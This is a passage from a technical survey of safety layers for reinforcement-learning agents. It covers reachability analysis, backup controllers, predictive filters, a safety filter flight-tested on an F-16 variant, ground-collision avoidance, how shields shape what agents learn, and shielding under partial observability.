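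The method assigns each state a value, which is the smallest future distance from the limit if the controller acts as well as possible. For the car, the best action is to brake fully, so the smallest distance to the wall is the distance left when it stops. The value is therefore d − v² / (2b), the same h as before. States with a value of at least 0 make up the invariant set. If the model includes disturbances such as wind, the method can calculate the value for the worst disturbances the model allows.

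In general, the value is the solution of a Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation, which computers usually solve on a grid. With 100 grid points per variable, the car's two variables require 10,000 points. An aircraft model with 8 variables requires 10¹⁶, which would take 80 petabytes to store at 8 bytes per point. A quadrotor model with 13 variables requires 10²⁶. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge advances in solving these equations but conclude that this growth still rules the method out in practice for high-dimensional systems.

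*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that covering every model that might be correct would multiply the computation again. Methods that analyse the situation during operation avoid this, but most, like the online shield for the service robot, predict only a limited time ahead, and they often sacrifice precision or generality for speed.

### Backup controllers and the Simplex design

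Many safety layers avoid computing the whole invariant set by relying on a single backup controller that is known to work. In the Simplex architecture, which Phan, Grosu and colleagues describe in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, a powerful but unverified controller normally runs the system. A verified backup controller takes over when the next action would take the system outside the recoverable region, which is the set of states from which the backup can guarantee safety.

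For a rover whose backup controller simply brakes, the recoverable region is every state in which the braking distance is less than the distance to the nearest obstacle. When deciding whether to switch to the backup controller, the layer must account for the time until the next check. Suppose a car is moving at 10 m/s, the layer checks every 0.5 s, and the agent proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². By the next check, the car will have travelled 5.25 m and reached 11 m/s, and it will need another 12.1 m to stop. The layer can therefore allow the acceleration only if the nearest obstacle is at least 17.35 m away.

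In the traditional design, the backup controller then stays in control permanently, so a rover that has braked once would never complete its mission. Phan and colleagues therefore add a rule for returning control to the learned controller. In one version, the layer simulates the next several steps and switches back only if the learned controller would not trigger another takeover in that time. In the other, it waits until the state is far enough inside the recoverable region. Both versions prevent rapid switching between the two controllers, and they don't weaken the guarantee because they are stricter than the safety condition requires.

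Relying on one escape maneuver makes the layer less permissive. A car can sometimes swerve around an obstacle when it is too late to brake, but if the backup controller only brakes, the layer has to intervene earlier.

### Planning an escape at every step

A predictive safety filter computes a new escape plan at every step, so it doesn't depend on a fixed manoeuvre. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes such a filter.

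1. The filter searches for a sequence of N actions that keeps every predicted state within its limits and ends in a set of states already known to be safe, such as standing still. The first action should be as close as possible to the agent's proposal.
2. If there is such a sequence, the filter carries out its first action. The proposal passes unchanged if a safe plan can begin with it.
3. If there is none, the filter searches for a shorter plan. At least one exists, because the rest of the last successful plan still leads to the safe set.
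4. Once that plan has run its course, the system is in the safe set, and a known controller keeps it there.

If a plan exists at the start and the model is exact, the system therefore stays within its limits forever, even though each plan covers only N steps. Shorter plans can make the filter more restrictive. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 2 s to stop from 10 m/s. If the plans cover only 1 s and must end with the car stopped, the filter can't let the car go much faster than 5 m/s, even on an empty road.

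Wabersich and Zeilinger also allow for a model learned from data. The filter then plans with tighter limits, leaving a margin in case the true path deviates from the predicted one. This margin grows with each step into the future. The filter lets the system enter regions with little data, but only cautiously. It guarantees, with at least a chosen probability, that the system stays within its limits for the entire run, unlike the per-step thresholds in the previous section. The researchers demonstrated the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up without overshooting the top, starting with data only from around its lowest position.

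In a later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that minor deviations from the model can make such a filter fail, because there may then be no plan that satisfies all the limits. They add a second planning problem with soft limits, which a plan can exceed for a penalty. This problem always has a solution, and under the model its solutions bring the system back to states where the original filter works, though the system may break the limits in the meantime.

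### A safety filter on a fighter jet

Singletary and colleagues combine barrier functions with a backup manoeuvre, so that a single simulated flight replaces a grid with 10¹⁶ entries. Their system, Guardrails, simulates the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state over a fixed period. It records the smallest distance from any limit along this path and whether the aircraft reaches a safe condition by the end. From these it computes a value h, which is at least 0 if the backup still works.

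A standard barrier-function filter would also need to know how h changes with each state variable, which is expensive for a model of this size. Guardrails instead blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

command = (1 − λ) · pilot + λ · backup, with λ = e^(−β · max(0, h))

Far from the limits, h is large and λ is almost 0, so the pilot flies freely. At h = 0, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. A larger β postpones the intervention. The blended commands provably keep the modelled aircraft within its safe set.

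The backup manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, which leads away from both a boundary on the map and an altitude limit. The turn takes a lot of space, with a radius of about 2.4 km at 200 m/s and a 60° bank.

In September 2024, the system supervised a human pilot in an X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter jet. Over five flights, it completed 14 tests in which the pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and load factor (the g-force on the aircraft). In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them. The researchers know of no earlier use of barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

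The researchers report that the system enforced all the limits in every test, but their measurements show that the load factor went past its limits of 0.2 and 4 g by fractions of a g. To enforce these limits, Guardrails only clamps the command. That is enough in the model, where the load factor follows the command with a simple lag and never overshoots. The researchers attribute the overshoots to the delay between the command and the aircraft's response. But a simple lag would only delay the response, so the real aircraft evidently behaved somewhat differently from the model. The model also treats the aircraft as a point mass and ignores wind. An overshoot of this size matters little at 4 g, but it would matter if the limit were the load at which a wing breaks.

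The flights are strong evidence that the method works on a real aircraft with fast dynamics. They did not include a learned policy, although an AI pilot can also fly the aircraft. A policy in training might try combinations of commands that a test pilot would not think of.

### Shields extracted from proofs

A proof in symbols can also avoid the grid. Feng and colleagues describe a train that has to stop before a point e. Its position is x, its speed is v, it can accelerate at A or brake at B, and the controller makes a new decision at least every T seconds. Braking is always allowed, but accelerating is allowed only if

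x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)² / (2B) ≤ e

This is the calculation from the car example, with letters instead of numbers. The first three terms give the position after T seconds of acceleration, and the last gives the braking distance from the new speed. To prove that the rule is safe, a designer shows that x + v² / (2B) ≤ e holds at the start and still holds after every cycle of control and motion. Feng and colleagues write such proofs in differential dynamic logic, a language for programs that interact with differential equations, and a program called a proof assistant checks each step.

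One proof covers all speeds and all positive values of A, B and T. The shield only has to evaluate an inequality, which takes almost no time. But someone has to find the invariant and often guide the proof by hand, which takes expertise for a system more complex than a train on a track.

The shield can also become more permissive as it gathers data about the train. Suppose the actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown constants. The shield starts with cautious bounds on θ and φ and assumes the weakest braking those bounds allow. If B is 5 m/s², θ is at least 0.8 and φ is at most 0.5 m/s², the guaranteed braking is at least 0.8 × 5 − 0.5 = 3.5 m/s², so the train needs up to 14.3 m to stop from 10 m/s. If measurements later show that θ is at least 0.95 and φ is at most 0.15 m/s², the maximum stopping distance falls to 10.9 m. The designer has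 to prove that tighter bounds can never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. Because the measurements are noisy, the overall guarantee holds with a chosen probability instead of certainty.

This method handles unknown values that fit the model, and a monitor can use the same equations to detect when the model no longer fits. For example, if a train's brakes slow it at exactly 5 m/s², full braking from 10 m/s brings it to 9.5 m/s after 0.1 s. If the measured speed is 9.6 m/s and the sensor is accurate enough to rule out noise, the model is wrong and the proof no longer applies. The monitor can then raise an alarm or switch to a more cautious shield.

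As with the tank's alarm, the warning can come too late. The measured speed implies that the brakes slow the train at only 4 m/s². At that rate the train needs 12.5 m to stop, but it may have started braking with only 10 m left. A brake test early in the trip would have revealed the fault in time. Brakes that weaken during the trip are harder to deal with, because earlier measurements then make the shield too permissive.

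### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Military jets have used a safety layer with a backup manoeuvre for more than a decade. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over when an aircraft is about to hit the ground because its pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), an article from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, reports that crashes of this kind account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

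The system uses GPS and a digital map of the terrain, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. The Air Force Reserve Command says that when the predicted trajectory touches the terrain profile, an autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the ground. The prediction has to include the recovery itself, just as the car's h includes the braking distance. A jet diving at 200 m/s at an angle of 30° loses roughly 140 m of altitude during a 5 g pull, plus another 100 m for every second it spends rolling upright beforehand.

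According to the Air Combat Command, the system must prevent ground collisions and should activate only when necessary. The second requirement is a form of permissiveness. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so activating too early would interfere with their missions. Pilots can also override the system.

The Air Force Reserve Command says the system was first installed in F-16s in 2013, after nearly three decades of development. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that retrofitting of two F-16 versions began in September 2014, and that the system saved two pilots within four months. In the last two months of 2014, when the retrofit had just begun, two other F-16 pilots died in the kind of crash the system is meant to prevent. The F-35 has had the system since 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will begin fitting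 it to two types of jet.

The running totals come from the manufacturer and the press. In May 2020, Lockheed Martin counted 10 pilots and nine F-16s saved, in a post reproduced by Defence Blog. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* gives a later count of 12 F-16s and three F-22s. Some of these pilots might have recovered by themselves, so the number of prevented crashes could be lower. The cases are clearest when the pilot was unconscious. Popular Science describes two from 2020, both in F-16s over Nevada, in which the Air Force credits the system with saving the pilot's life. The totals also leave out crashes the system failed to prevent and recoveries it started unnecessarily.

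This problem is easier than most that a learning agent would face because the ground doesn't move, surveyors can map it in advance, and the same manoeuvre works almost everywhere. The Air Force Research Laboratory and its partners have also developed a version that prevents collisions between aircraft, which has to predict where another pilot will fly.

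## How a safety layer changes what the agent learns

Auto GCAS supervises pilots who already know how to fly, whereas an agent in training is still learning from the rewards it receives. A safety layer affects those rewards whenever it blocks or replaces an action.

### The layer as part of the environment

Suppose the hot-water tank contains 95 litres and the valve is closed. The agent proposes to open it, and the shield keeps it closed. If the shield does this every time, the agent learns that choosing "open" at 95 litres never raises the level. This is true while the shield is active, but opening the valve can raise the level without it.

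Krasowski and colleagues describe this combination as a new Markov decision process. If the layer allows action a in state s, the next state follows the original probabilities P(s′ | s, a). If it replaces the action, they become

P_new(s′ | s, a) = Σ R(b | s) · P(s′ | s, b)

where the sum runs over the safe actions b, and R(b | s) is the probability that the layer chooses b as the replacement. The expected reward changes in the same way. With masking, the new process is simply the old one without the unsafe actions.

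Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that every algorithm that converges in ordinary Markov decision processes also converges with a shield. Q-learning, for example, keeps a table of Q-values, which estimate the return from each action in each state. It converges if the agent keeps trying every action and the updates to the table shrink at a suitable rate. With a shield, it learns the best policy for the shielded tank. That policy may earn less than the best safe policy if the shield blocks more actions than necessary.

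The argument has two conditions.

- The layer must choose its replacements with fixed probabilities. These may depend on the state and on what the agent proposed, but they must not change over time.
- The agent must observe the state of the shield as well as that of the environment. For the tank, this includes the time since the valve last changed. A shield that decides from the current state of the environment alone needs no such addition.

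The argument only carries over guarantees that an algorithm already has. Most algorithms that use neural networks have no general proof of convergence, with or without a shield.

### When the layer changes during training

Some layers are designed to violate the first condition. Waga and colleagues' shield learns its model from the agent's experience, and the train's shield becomes more permissive as measurements are collected.

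Suppose a shield at first allows the agent to open the valve at up to 90 litres and later, with better data on the inflow, at up to 93. Early in training, the agent proposes "open" at 92 litres, the valve stays closed, and the agent records the return of a closed valve. After the change, opening might earn more, but the agent finds out only if it tries "open" at 92 litres again. Training schedules usually reduce exploration over time, so it may never try. A shield that becomes stricter causes the opposite problem, because the agent's Q-values are partly based on actions that the shield no longer allows.

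In both cases the outcome of a proposal depends on when the agent makes it, so the process is no longer a Markov decision process with fixed probabilities and the proof does not apply. Learning can still work in practice, and safety does not depend on whether it converges. If the designer stops changing the layer at some point, the proof applies from then on, provided the agent continues to explore. The designer could also add the layer's current settings to the state, but this makes the learning problem larger.

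### Which action gets the credit

When the safety layer replaces an action, the environment receives a different action from the one the agent proposed. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways the agent can learn from this.

The earlier example of the tank at 95 litres can be treated as a single decision. Keeping the valve closed earns 5 points. Opening it would cause a flood, so the shield always replaces "open" with "closed". Both Q-values start at 0, and the penalty, if any, is 2 points. After many attempts, the agent has learned these values.

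| What the agent updates after a replacement | Q-value of "open" | Q-value of "closed" | What it then prefers to propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposed action, without a penalty | 5 | 5 | Either |
| The proposed action, with a penalty | 3 | 5 | "Closed" |
| The executed action only | 0 | 5 | "Closed" |
| Both: the proposed action with a penalty, the executed one without | 3 | 5 | "Closed" |

The third option credits the action that produced the reward, which makes it look the most accurate, but it never corrects the starting value of 0 for "open". If the table had started at 10, the agent would propose "open" at every visit. A neural network has no separate entry for each state, so its estimate for "open" at 95 litres also depends on what it has learned at 80 litres, where opening may be a good choice.

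The third option also suits off-policy algorithms better than on-policy ones. On-policy algorithms, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), assume that the actions they learn from come from the current policy, and an action chosen by the safety layer violates this assumption. Off-policy algorithms, such as Q-learning, can learn from actions that did not come from the current policy.

A penalty can mislead an agent that doesn't observe the shield's state. If the shield blocks "open" at 50 litres only while the valve is locked, the penalties lower the average value of "open" at that level. The agent may then avoid "open" even when the valve is unlocked.

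### What happens without the layer

In the first row of the table, the agent has no reason to prefer the safe action. This does no harm while the shield is in place. If someone removes the shield after training, an agent that picks at random between equally valued actions floods the tank half the time.

Proposing unsafe actions is sometimes the easiest way to earn a high reward. Suppose a car earns points for speed, and a projection layer reduces its acceleration to the highest safe value. The agent can always propose full throttle and rely on the layer to brake. This policy is simple to learn and works well with the layer, but without it the car drives into a wall at full speed.

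A penalty makes policies with unsafe actions less attractive, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that it does not guarantee that the final policy will avoid those actions. The agent may have rarely visited some states, or the penalty may be smaller than the gain from an unsafe action. They therefore keep the shield active after training, regardless of which action gets the credit during learning. Masking makes the agent dependent on the safety layer in a similar way, because an agent that could never choose an action has learned nothing about its consequences.

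### A benchmark of masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three kinds of layer on two simulated tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and holding a quadrotor at a fixed point. The quadrotor moves in a vertical plane, and random disturbances of limited size push it. All layers used the same precomputed invariant set. The researchers trained five common algorithms with ten random seeds each, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor.

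No agent with a safety layer broke a limit in either task. This follows from the proof, since the disturbances stayed within the assumed range. The agents without a layer still broke limits during training, even after their performance levelled off.

The differences between the methods were clearer on the quadrotor. The table gives the average reward over 30 test episodes after training (closer to 0 is better), followed by the share of steps in which the layer changed the action. It covers PPO and two off-policy algorithms, TD3 and SAC, all with continuous actions. Without a penalty, these agents attributed the reward to the action they had proposed, even when the layer had changed it.

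| Layer | PPO | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.86 | −0.90 | −0.88 |
| Projection | −0.31; 47% | −0.25; 26% | −0.20; 52% |
| Projection, with penalty | −0.33; 44% | −0.22; 26% | −0.19; 49% |
| Random safe action | −0.39; 23% | −0.19; 12% | −0.15; 5% |
| Random safe action, with penalty | −0.28; 10% | −0.21; 13% | −0.15; 5% |
| Backup controller | −0.27; 27% | −0.26; 5% | −0.21; 17% |
| Backup controller, with penalty | −0.31; 8% | −0.20; 5% | −0.17; 4% |

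The unshielded agents in the table had violation rates of 0.94 to 0.96, so they had evidently not learned to hover. The layers improved both safety and reward, although the comparison is with agents that failed at the task.

Averaged over all five algorithms, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned more reward than projection or masking. The differences between individual rows are less reliable, especially for PPO, where the reward varied by about 0.1 between episodes in many configurations. Krasowski and colleagues review a study of energy systems in which a backup controller worked better than random replacement, so which of the two works better probably depends on the task.

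Adding a penalty produced the highest average reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection. The effect was large for PPO with discrete actions, where the penalty reduced projection's interventions from 46% of steps to 2%. For SAC with projection, the penalty had little effect. Crediting only the executed action worked badly with PPO, as expected. When PPO was trained this way with continuous actions and random replacements, the safety layer still had to correct 86% of the agent's steps after training.

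The percentage of steps in which a safety layer corrects an agent indicates how much the agent depends on the layer. An agent that needs corrections in half of its steps has not learned to stay within the limits by itself. Even one that needs them in only 5% may be unsafe without the layer, since a single bad action can cause a crash.

Masking gave mixed results for continuous actions. It earned −0.16 with TD3, the best result for that algorithm, but −0.43 with PPO. Masking rescales the agent's full range of actions to the safe range. If proposals run from −1 to 1 and the safe actions from −0.5 to 0.5, a proposal of 0.8 becomes 0.4. This only works if the safe actions form a box with the same centre as the full range. Otherwise the layer must use a smaller box and forbid some safe actions.

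Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or a predictive filter. Small numerical errors sometimes left their projection problem without a solution, so the method needed a fallback. They tested two simple stabilisation tasks and call for tests on more complex ones.

### When many proposals become one action

Projection also hides differences between the actions an agent proposes. Suppose a throttle command can lie between −1 and 1, and the layer allows at most 0.5. Proposals of 0.6, 0.8 and 1 all become 0.5, lead to the same next state and earn the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. With two or more action components, projection maps all unsafe proposals on a line perpendicular to a straight boundary to the same point, and all proposals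 in a wedge outside a corner to that corner.

Many algorithms for continuous actions train two neural networks, an actor that proposes actions and a critic that estimates their returns. Training shifts the actor's proposals in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. Suppose the best throttle is 0.2 but the actor proposes 0.9. All proposals above 0.5 have the same return, so a perfect critic's estimate is flat there and the actor gets no signal to move towards 0.2.

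Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways to include the projection in training. In the first, the designer treats it as part of the environment, as in the convergence argument, and the critic estimates the return of the proposed action. In the second, the projection is the last step of the actor, and the critic estimates the return of the executed action. The algorithm then applies the chain rule:

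slope for the proposal = slope for the executed action × change in the executed action per unit of proposal

At 0.9, the last factor is exactly 0. The critic may have learned that less throttle than 0.5 would be better, but this information never reaches the actor. When a layer like that of Dalal and colleagues enforces one linear limit with sensitivity g, the last factor is the matrix

I − g gᵀ / (g · g)

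where I is the identity matrix. It removes the part of the slope along g and keeps the rest. For g = (1, 0), the actor learns only how to change the second component of its action.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that both designs have the same optimal values under mild assumptions, so the choice mainly affects how easily the agent finds a good policy. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the projection was part of the actor. A likely reason is that a critic trained on proposals learns only an approximation of the flat stretch above 0.5 and may keep some slope there, while the chain rule through the projection gives a gradient of exactly zero.

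The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the distance between the proposed and the executed action. With a weight of 1, the penalty reduces the reward by 0.4 points for a proposal of 0.9 and by 0.2 for one of 0.7, so lowering the proposal again increases the reward. A constant penalty would reduce the reward equally for both proposals, leaving the flat stretch flat. This probably explains why, in earlier work that Markgraf and colleagues cite, agents with a proportional penalty often did better than those with a constant one or none. Experiments with real quadrotors later confirmed the benefit. If the projection is part of the actor, the designer can add a similar penalty to the actor's training objective. With suitable remedies, this design matched or outperformed the other design across a range of environments.

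### Choosing a replacement by its future value

Most safety layers choose a replacement action that is safe, or close to the one the agent proposed, without considering whether it helps with the task. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) describes a shield that instead chooses the replacement by its expected return. Dyna-Q is a form of Q-learning that also stores a model of the environment and learns from simulated steps. The shield acts after training, when the environment may differ from the one the agent learned in.

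1. The shield checks whether the agent's policy stays safe for the next N steps. If it does, the agent proceeds as usual.
2. If not, the shield copies the Q-values of all states within N + 1 steps.
3. It simulates steps from nearby states, replaces unsafe actions in the simulation as it would in reality, and updates the copied Q-values with the results.
4. The agent usually takes the action with the highest updated value and occasionally a random one. A final safety check replaces this action if it is unsafe.

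Suppose a new obstacle blocks the agent's path. In the original table, moving forward has a value of 40 and a detour 36. Each step costs 1 point, the discount factor is 0.99, and the safety check replaces "forward" with "stop". If each simulated step fully updates the value, "forward" falls to −1 + 0.99 × 40 = 38.6, then to 37.2 and then to 35.8. The detour now has the highest value, so the agent takes it.

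Jin and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds. In one, new obstacles blocked the route the agent had learned. The agent crashed without a shield. A shield that replaced unsafe moves with "stop" kept it safe, but the agent stood in front of the obstacle forever. With the predictive shield at N = 0, the agent moved back and forth in a loop, probably because the surrounding cells kept their outdated values. With N = 1, it reached the goal, taking on average 6% more steps than the shortest route. N = 2 reduced the excess to 5% but raised the computation time per step from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds.

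In the other grid, a gate on the shortest route stayed closed until the third step. An agent retrained there learned a detour and took 35% more steps than necessary on average. The agent with the predictive shield took 6% more, because it returned to the original route once the gate opened. The simple "stop" shield did best because waiting at the gate was optimal. If the gate stayed closed until the seventh step or later, the detour would be better than waiting.

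The final check guarantees safety even if the simulated returns are wrong, as long as the safety model is correct. The shield finds the best route only with a complete model, static obstacles, enough simulated steps and a horizon that covers every reachable state. Moving obstacles are much harder to handle, because one that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, more than half of a 7 × 7 grid.

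### Why layers speed up some agents and hold others back

In the benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues, agents with a safety layer learned about as fast as unshielded ones or faster, and they earned more reward at the start. One reason is that they had fewer actions to explore. They also lose less training time in tasks where a crash ends the episode. The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues can speed up learning further if the agent submits a ranking of three actions. When all three are unsafe, the agent can update the values of all three and of the replacement action after a single step.

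But a safety layer also limits the agent's experience. An unshielded agent sometimes learns more about how the environment works by trying unsafe actions. A layer that blocks many safe actions can also rule out the best policy.

Penalties for corrections can also hinder learning. In the larger grid world of Alshiekh and colleagues, the shielded agent that submitted three actions and received no penalties found the best path, while the other shielded agents, which submitted one action or received penalties, settled for a worse one. On the quadrotor, penalties helped on average. The tasks may explain the difference. The quadrotor's target lies well inside the safe set, so an agent that avoids corrections also moves towards its goal. In the grid, the agent had to get past walls and a moving opponent, so exploring was more likely to incur penalties.

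Projection tends to keep agents near the boundary of the safe set. If proposals are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the limit is 0.5, a quarter of all executed actions are exactly 0.5. Random replacements would spread that quarter over the whole safe range, giving the agent more experience of other actions. Krasowski and colleagues found that an action on the boundary often leaves fewer safe actions at the next step, so a few unsafe proposals in a row can leave the agent with very few. Jin and colleagues warn that layers which intervene only at the last moment can cause a robot to oscillate at the boundary or get stuck there. Krasowski and colleagues suggest projecting actions to a point inside the safe set, at a learned distance from the boundary.

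## When keeping an observable in range implies safety, and when it does not

The layers described so far keep a monitored quantity, or observable, within its bounds. This rules out the hazard only if no hazardous state can produce an in-range value.

### The exact condition

Let o(x) be the value of the observable in state x, R its permitted range and S the safe set. Staying in range implies safety exactly when

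for every reachable state x: if o(x) ∈ R, then x ∈ S

A state is reachable if the system can get there while the safety layer is running. If any reachable state is in range but unsafe, keeping the observable in range does not guarantee safety. Safe states do not all have to be in range. If the tank's upper bound is 95 litres but a level of 97 is still safe, the bound only makes the layer stricter than necessary.

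Suppose a lift must never move with its door open, and the safety layer monitors only its speed, with a limit of 2 m/s. Moving at 1 m/s with the door open is within the limit but unsafe. If a mechanical interlock stops the motor whenever the door is open, the lift can't reach that state, so staying within the limit implies safety. If the interlock wears out, this is no longer true, although the speed readings look the same as before.

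The condition above doesn't guarantee that a layer can keep the observable in range. A car whose distance to a wall is above zero has not hit the wall, so the condition holds for that distance. But at 10 m/s and 8 m from the wall, the car from the earlier example can't stop in time, and no layer can keep the distance above zero. In a room with a faulty gas heater, a thermostat can hold the temperature at 20 °C all winter while carbon monoxide builds up, so the temperature stays in range but the room becomes unsafe. A safety argument needs both the condition above and an invariant set, in which the layer can always keep the observable in range.

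### Hazards that no sensor measures

Kushwaha and colleagues list quantities that must stay within limits at every step, such as a drone's altitude, the pressure in a chemical plant and the dose in a medical treatment. Each limit prevents only some kinds of harm. A drone that stays within its altitude range won't hit flat ground, but it can still hit another drone at the same altitude.

A limit on each dose does not limit the daily total. Adults should usually take at most 1 g of paracetamol at a time and 4 g per day. A program that checks only single doses would allow 1 g every hour, or 24 g per day. The total is easy to add to the check here, because the program can store the doses of the last 24 hours.

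A designer can sometimes limit a quantity that is hard to measure by keeping an easily measured one in range. Suppose a workshop has no methane sensor, but its ventilation system measures the airflow. If at most 0.1 m³ of methane can leak per minute and the fan removes at least 10 m³ of well-mixed air per minute, the concentration settles at no more than 1%. Methane needs about 5% to burn, so an airflow in range implies that the room is safe, provided the leak stays within the assumed maximum. If a pipe breaks and releases 1 m³ per minute, the concentration can approach 10% while the airflow stays in range.

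### Variables that are safe separately but not together

Suppose a vessel is safe only if its temperature T and pressure P satisfy

T/100 + P/10 ≤ 1.5

and a safety layer limits T to 100 and P to 10. With T = 90 and P = 9, both values are in range, but the sum is 1.8, so the vessel is unsafe. State clipping would leave both values unchanged, because it treats each variable separately. If T and P can take any value from 0 up to their limits, one eighth of all permitted combinations are unsafe.

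The best remedy is to monitor the sum itself. This amounts to a pressure limit that depends on the temperature. At T = 90, for example, the pressure may be at most 6. If the layer can only handle separate limits, the designer has to tighten them, for example to 75 for T and 7.5 for P. Every combination within these limits is safe, but the layer then rules out more than a third of the safe combinations, including T = 100 with P = 5.

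Separate limits become more wasteful as the number of variables grows. If ten machines share a 32 A fuse, separate limits would have to hold each machine to 3.2 A, even when the other nine are off.

### States that look alike

Two states can also produce the same reading even though only one of them is dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of switching on a light, which is usually safe but not during a gas leak. If the agent can't detect gas, no range on its readings can exclude the dangerous state without also excluding the safe one.

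The usual model for such cases is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The agent receives an observation z with probability O(z | s) instead of the state s itself. A single observation may not distinguish two states, but the history of actions and observations often does. Carr and colleagues use this history to maintain the set B of all states the system could be in. After action a and observation z, the new set contains every state s′ for which

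P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and O(z | s′) > 0

The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set.

For example, suppose a robot is in a corridor of seven cells with a pit in cell 6. Moving right takes it one cell further, or two if it slips. It starts in cell 1 or 2, and its only sensor reports whether it is in the pit. After one move to the right, it could be in cell 2, 3 or 4. From cell 4, another move could end in the pit, so the shield blocks it, even if the robot is in cell 2. Now suppose the robot also has a camera that can detect a door marking cell 3. If the camera detects the door, the robot must be in cell 3. Moving right then leads to cell 4 or 5, from where the robot can still turn back, so the shield allows it.

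To compute the shield, an algorithm searches for a winning region as it did for the tank, except that each element of the region is a set of possible states. Junges, Jansen and Seshia's *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) gives the method and shows that every subset of a winning set is also winning, so ruling out possible states never makes the agent's position worse.

The shield doesn't need the transition probabilities, only a list of the transitions that can occur. For a rule that only forbids certain states, the list may include transitions that never happen, but it must not leave out any that do. If the shield must also keep the agent out of states from which it can't reach its goal, the list has to be exact. The model must also be correct about which observations each state can produce. Otherwise, an observation can remove the true state from the shield's set of possible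 states.

### Results and cost of shielding under partial observability

Carr and colleagues tested their shields in six grid worlds. In one, a rover has noisy readings of its position and battery level. In another, the agent has to escape a faster robot but can see only two cells ahead. The table gives the average number of violations across the six worlds for REINFORCE, a basic learning algorithm, which trained for 5,000 episodes. Each episode can contain at most one violation.

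| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the theorem because the model matched the simulator. The last row is more surprising because the agent learned to avoid most violations by itself when the researchers slowly reduced the probability that the shield was active. Five violations would still be too many if each were a serious accident. Carr and colleagues suggest removing a shield when it is overly cautious and a violation would be unfortunate but not safety-critical.

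Without a shield, an agent can be unsafe even when it is given the set of possible states. In one grid world with hidden traps, an agent that had this information moved south because the expected return was highest there, and hit a trap. In a smaller version of that world, an agent choosing randomly without a shield crashed after about 12 steps on average, while one choosing randomly with the shield reached the goal after about 47 steps.

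Sometimes the agent needs more information before it can act safely. In the grid with the faster robot, the agent can scan the whole grid instead of moving. At one point the shield blocked two moves because the other robot could have been in several places, and the agent scanned the grid to locate that robot. If the agent has no action that gathers the missing information, and one possible state requires braking while another requires accelerating, no shield can guarantee safety and the designer has to add a sensor.

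The main drawback is the amount of computation required. A model with 37 states has about 137 billion non-empty sets of states, although the agent may never encounter most of them. Computing the shields took between 2 seconds for a model with 37 states and 167 seconds for one with 5,976. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* later reported rapid growth in the grid with traps, where a shield took 18 seconds for 65 states, 598 for 101 and 6,314 for 257. With 401 states, the computation timed out, but splitting the model into smaller parts reduced the time to 1,605 seconds. The tank's shield took less than a second for a larger model because the water level is observable.

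The shields can also be too cautious. If the robot in the corridor is equally likely to start in cell 1 or 2 and slips 10% of the time, it has a 5% chance of being in cell 4 after its first move. A second move would have only a 0.5% chance of ending in the pit, but the shield blocks it. The problem is worse if a neural network interprets camera images. If the network occasionally confuses any state with any other, its output can't rule out any state, so the set of possible states hardly shrinks.

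Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, therefore reintroduce probabilities. They use labelled data to estimate an interval for the probability that the perception system reports each observation in each state. From these intervals and the history, their shield computes a range of possible beliefs, where a belief assigns a probability to each state. It allows an action if, under every belief in the range, the action has a probability of at least β of being acceptable in the true state. Suppose the probability of being in a cell where moving right is dangerous lies between 2% and 8%. In the worst case, moving right is acceptable with a probability of 92%, so the shield allows it for β = 0.9 but not for β = 0.95.

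This improved safety over existing methods in four simulated tasks, including one in which an aircraft uses a camera to follow a runway's centre line. But the guarantee is weaker than that of Carr and colleagues, because it covers a limited number of steps, allows some risk, and holds only with high confidence in the data. The version with this guarantee deliberately overestimates the range of beliefs, and was too slow for the largest models. A faster version based on sampling handles larger models but does not have the same guarantee.

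### Limits on the average

The bounds discussed so far apply at every step. Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning uses a different kind of limit, the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost function c to the ordinary model, for example the amount of water spilled. The agent maximises its expected return subject to

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

where c₀, c₁ and so on are the costs at successive steps, and E is the average over all possible runs.

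A common solution method subtracts a penalty from the reward, r − λc, and adjusts its size λ during training:
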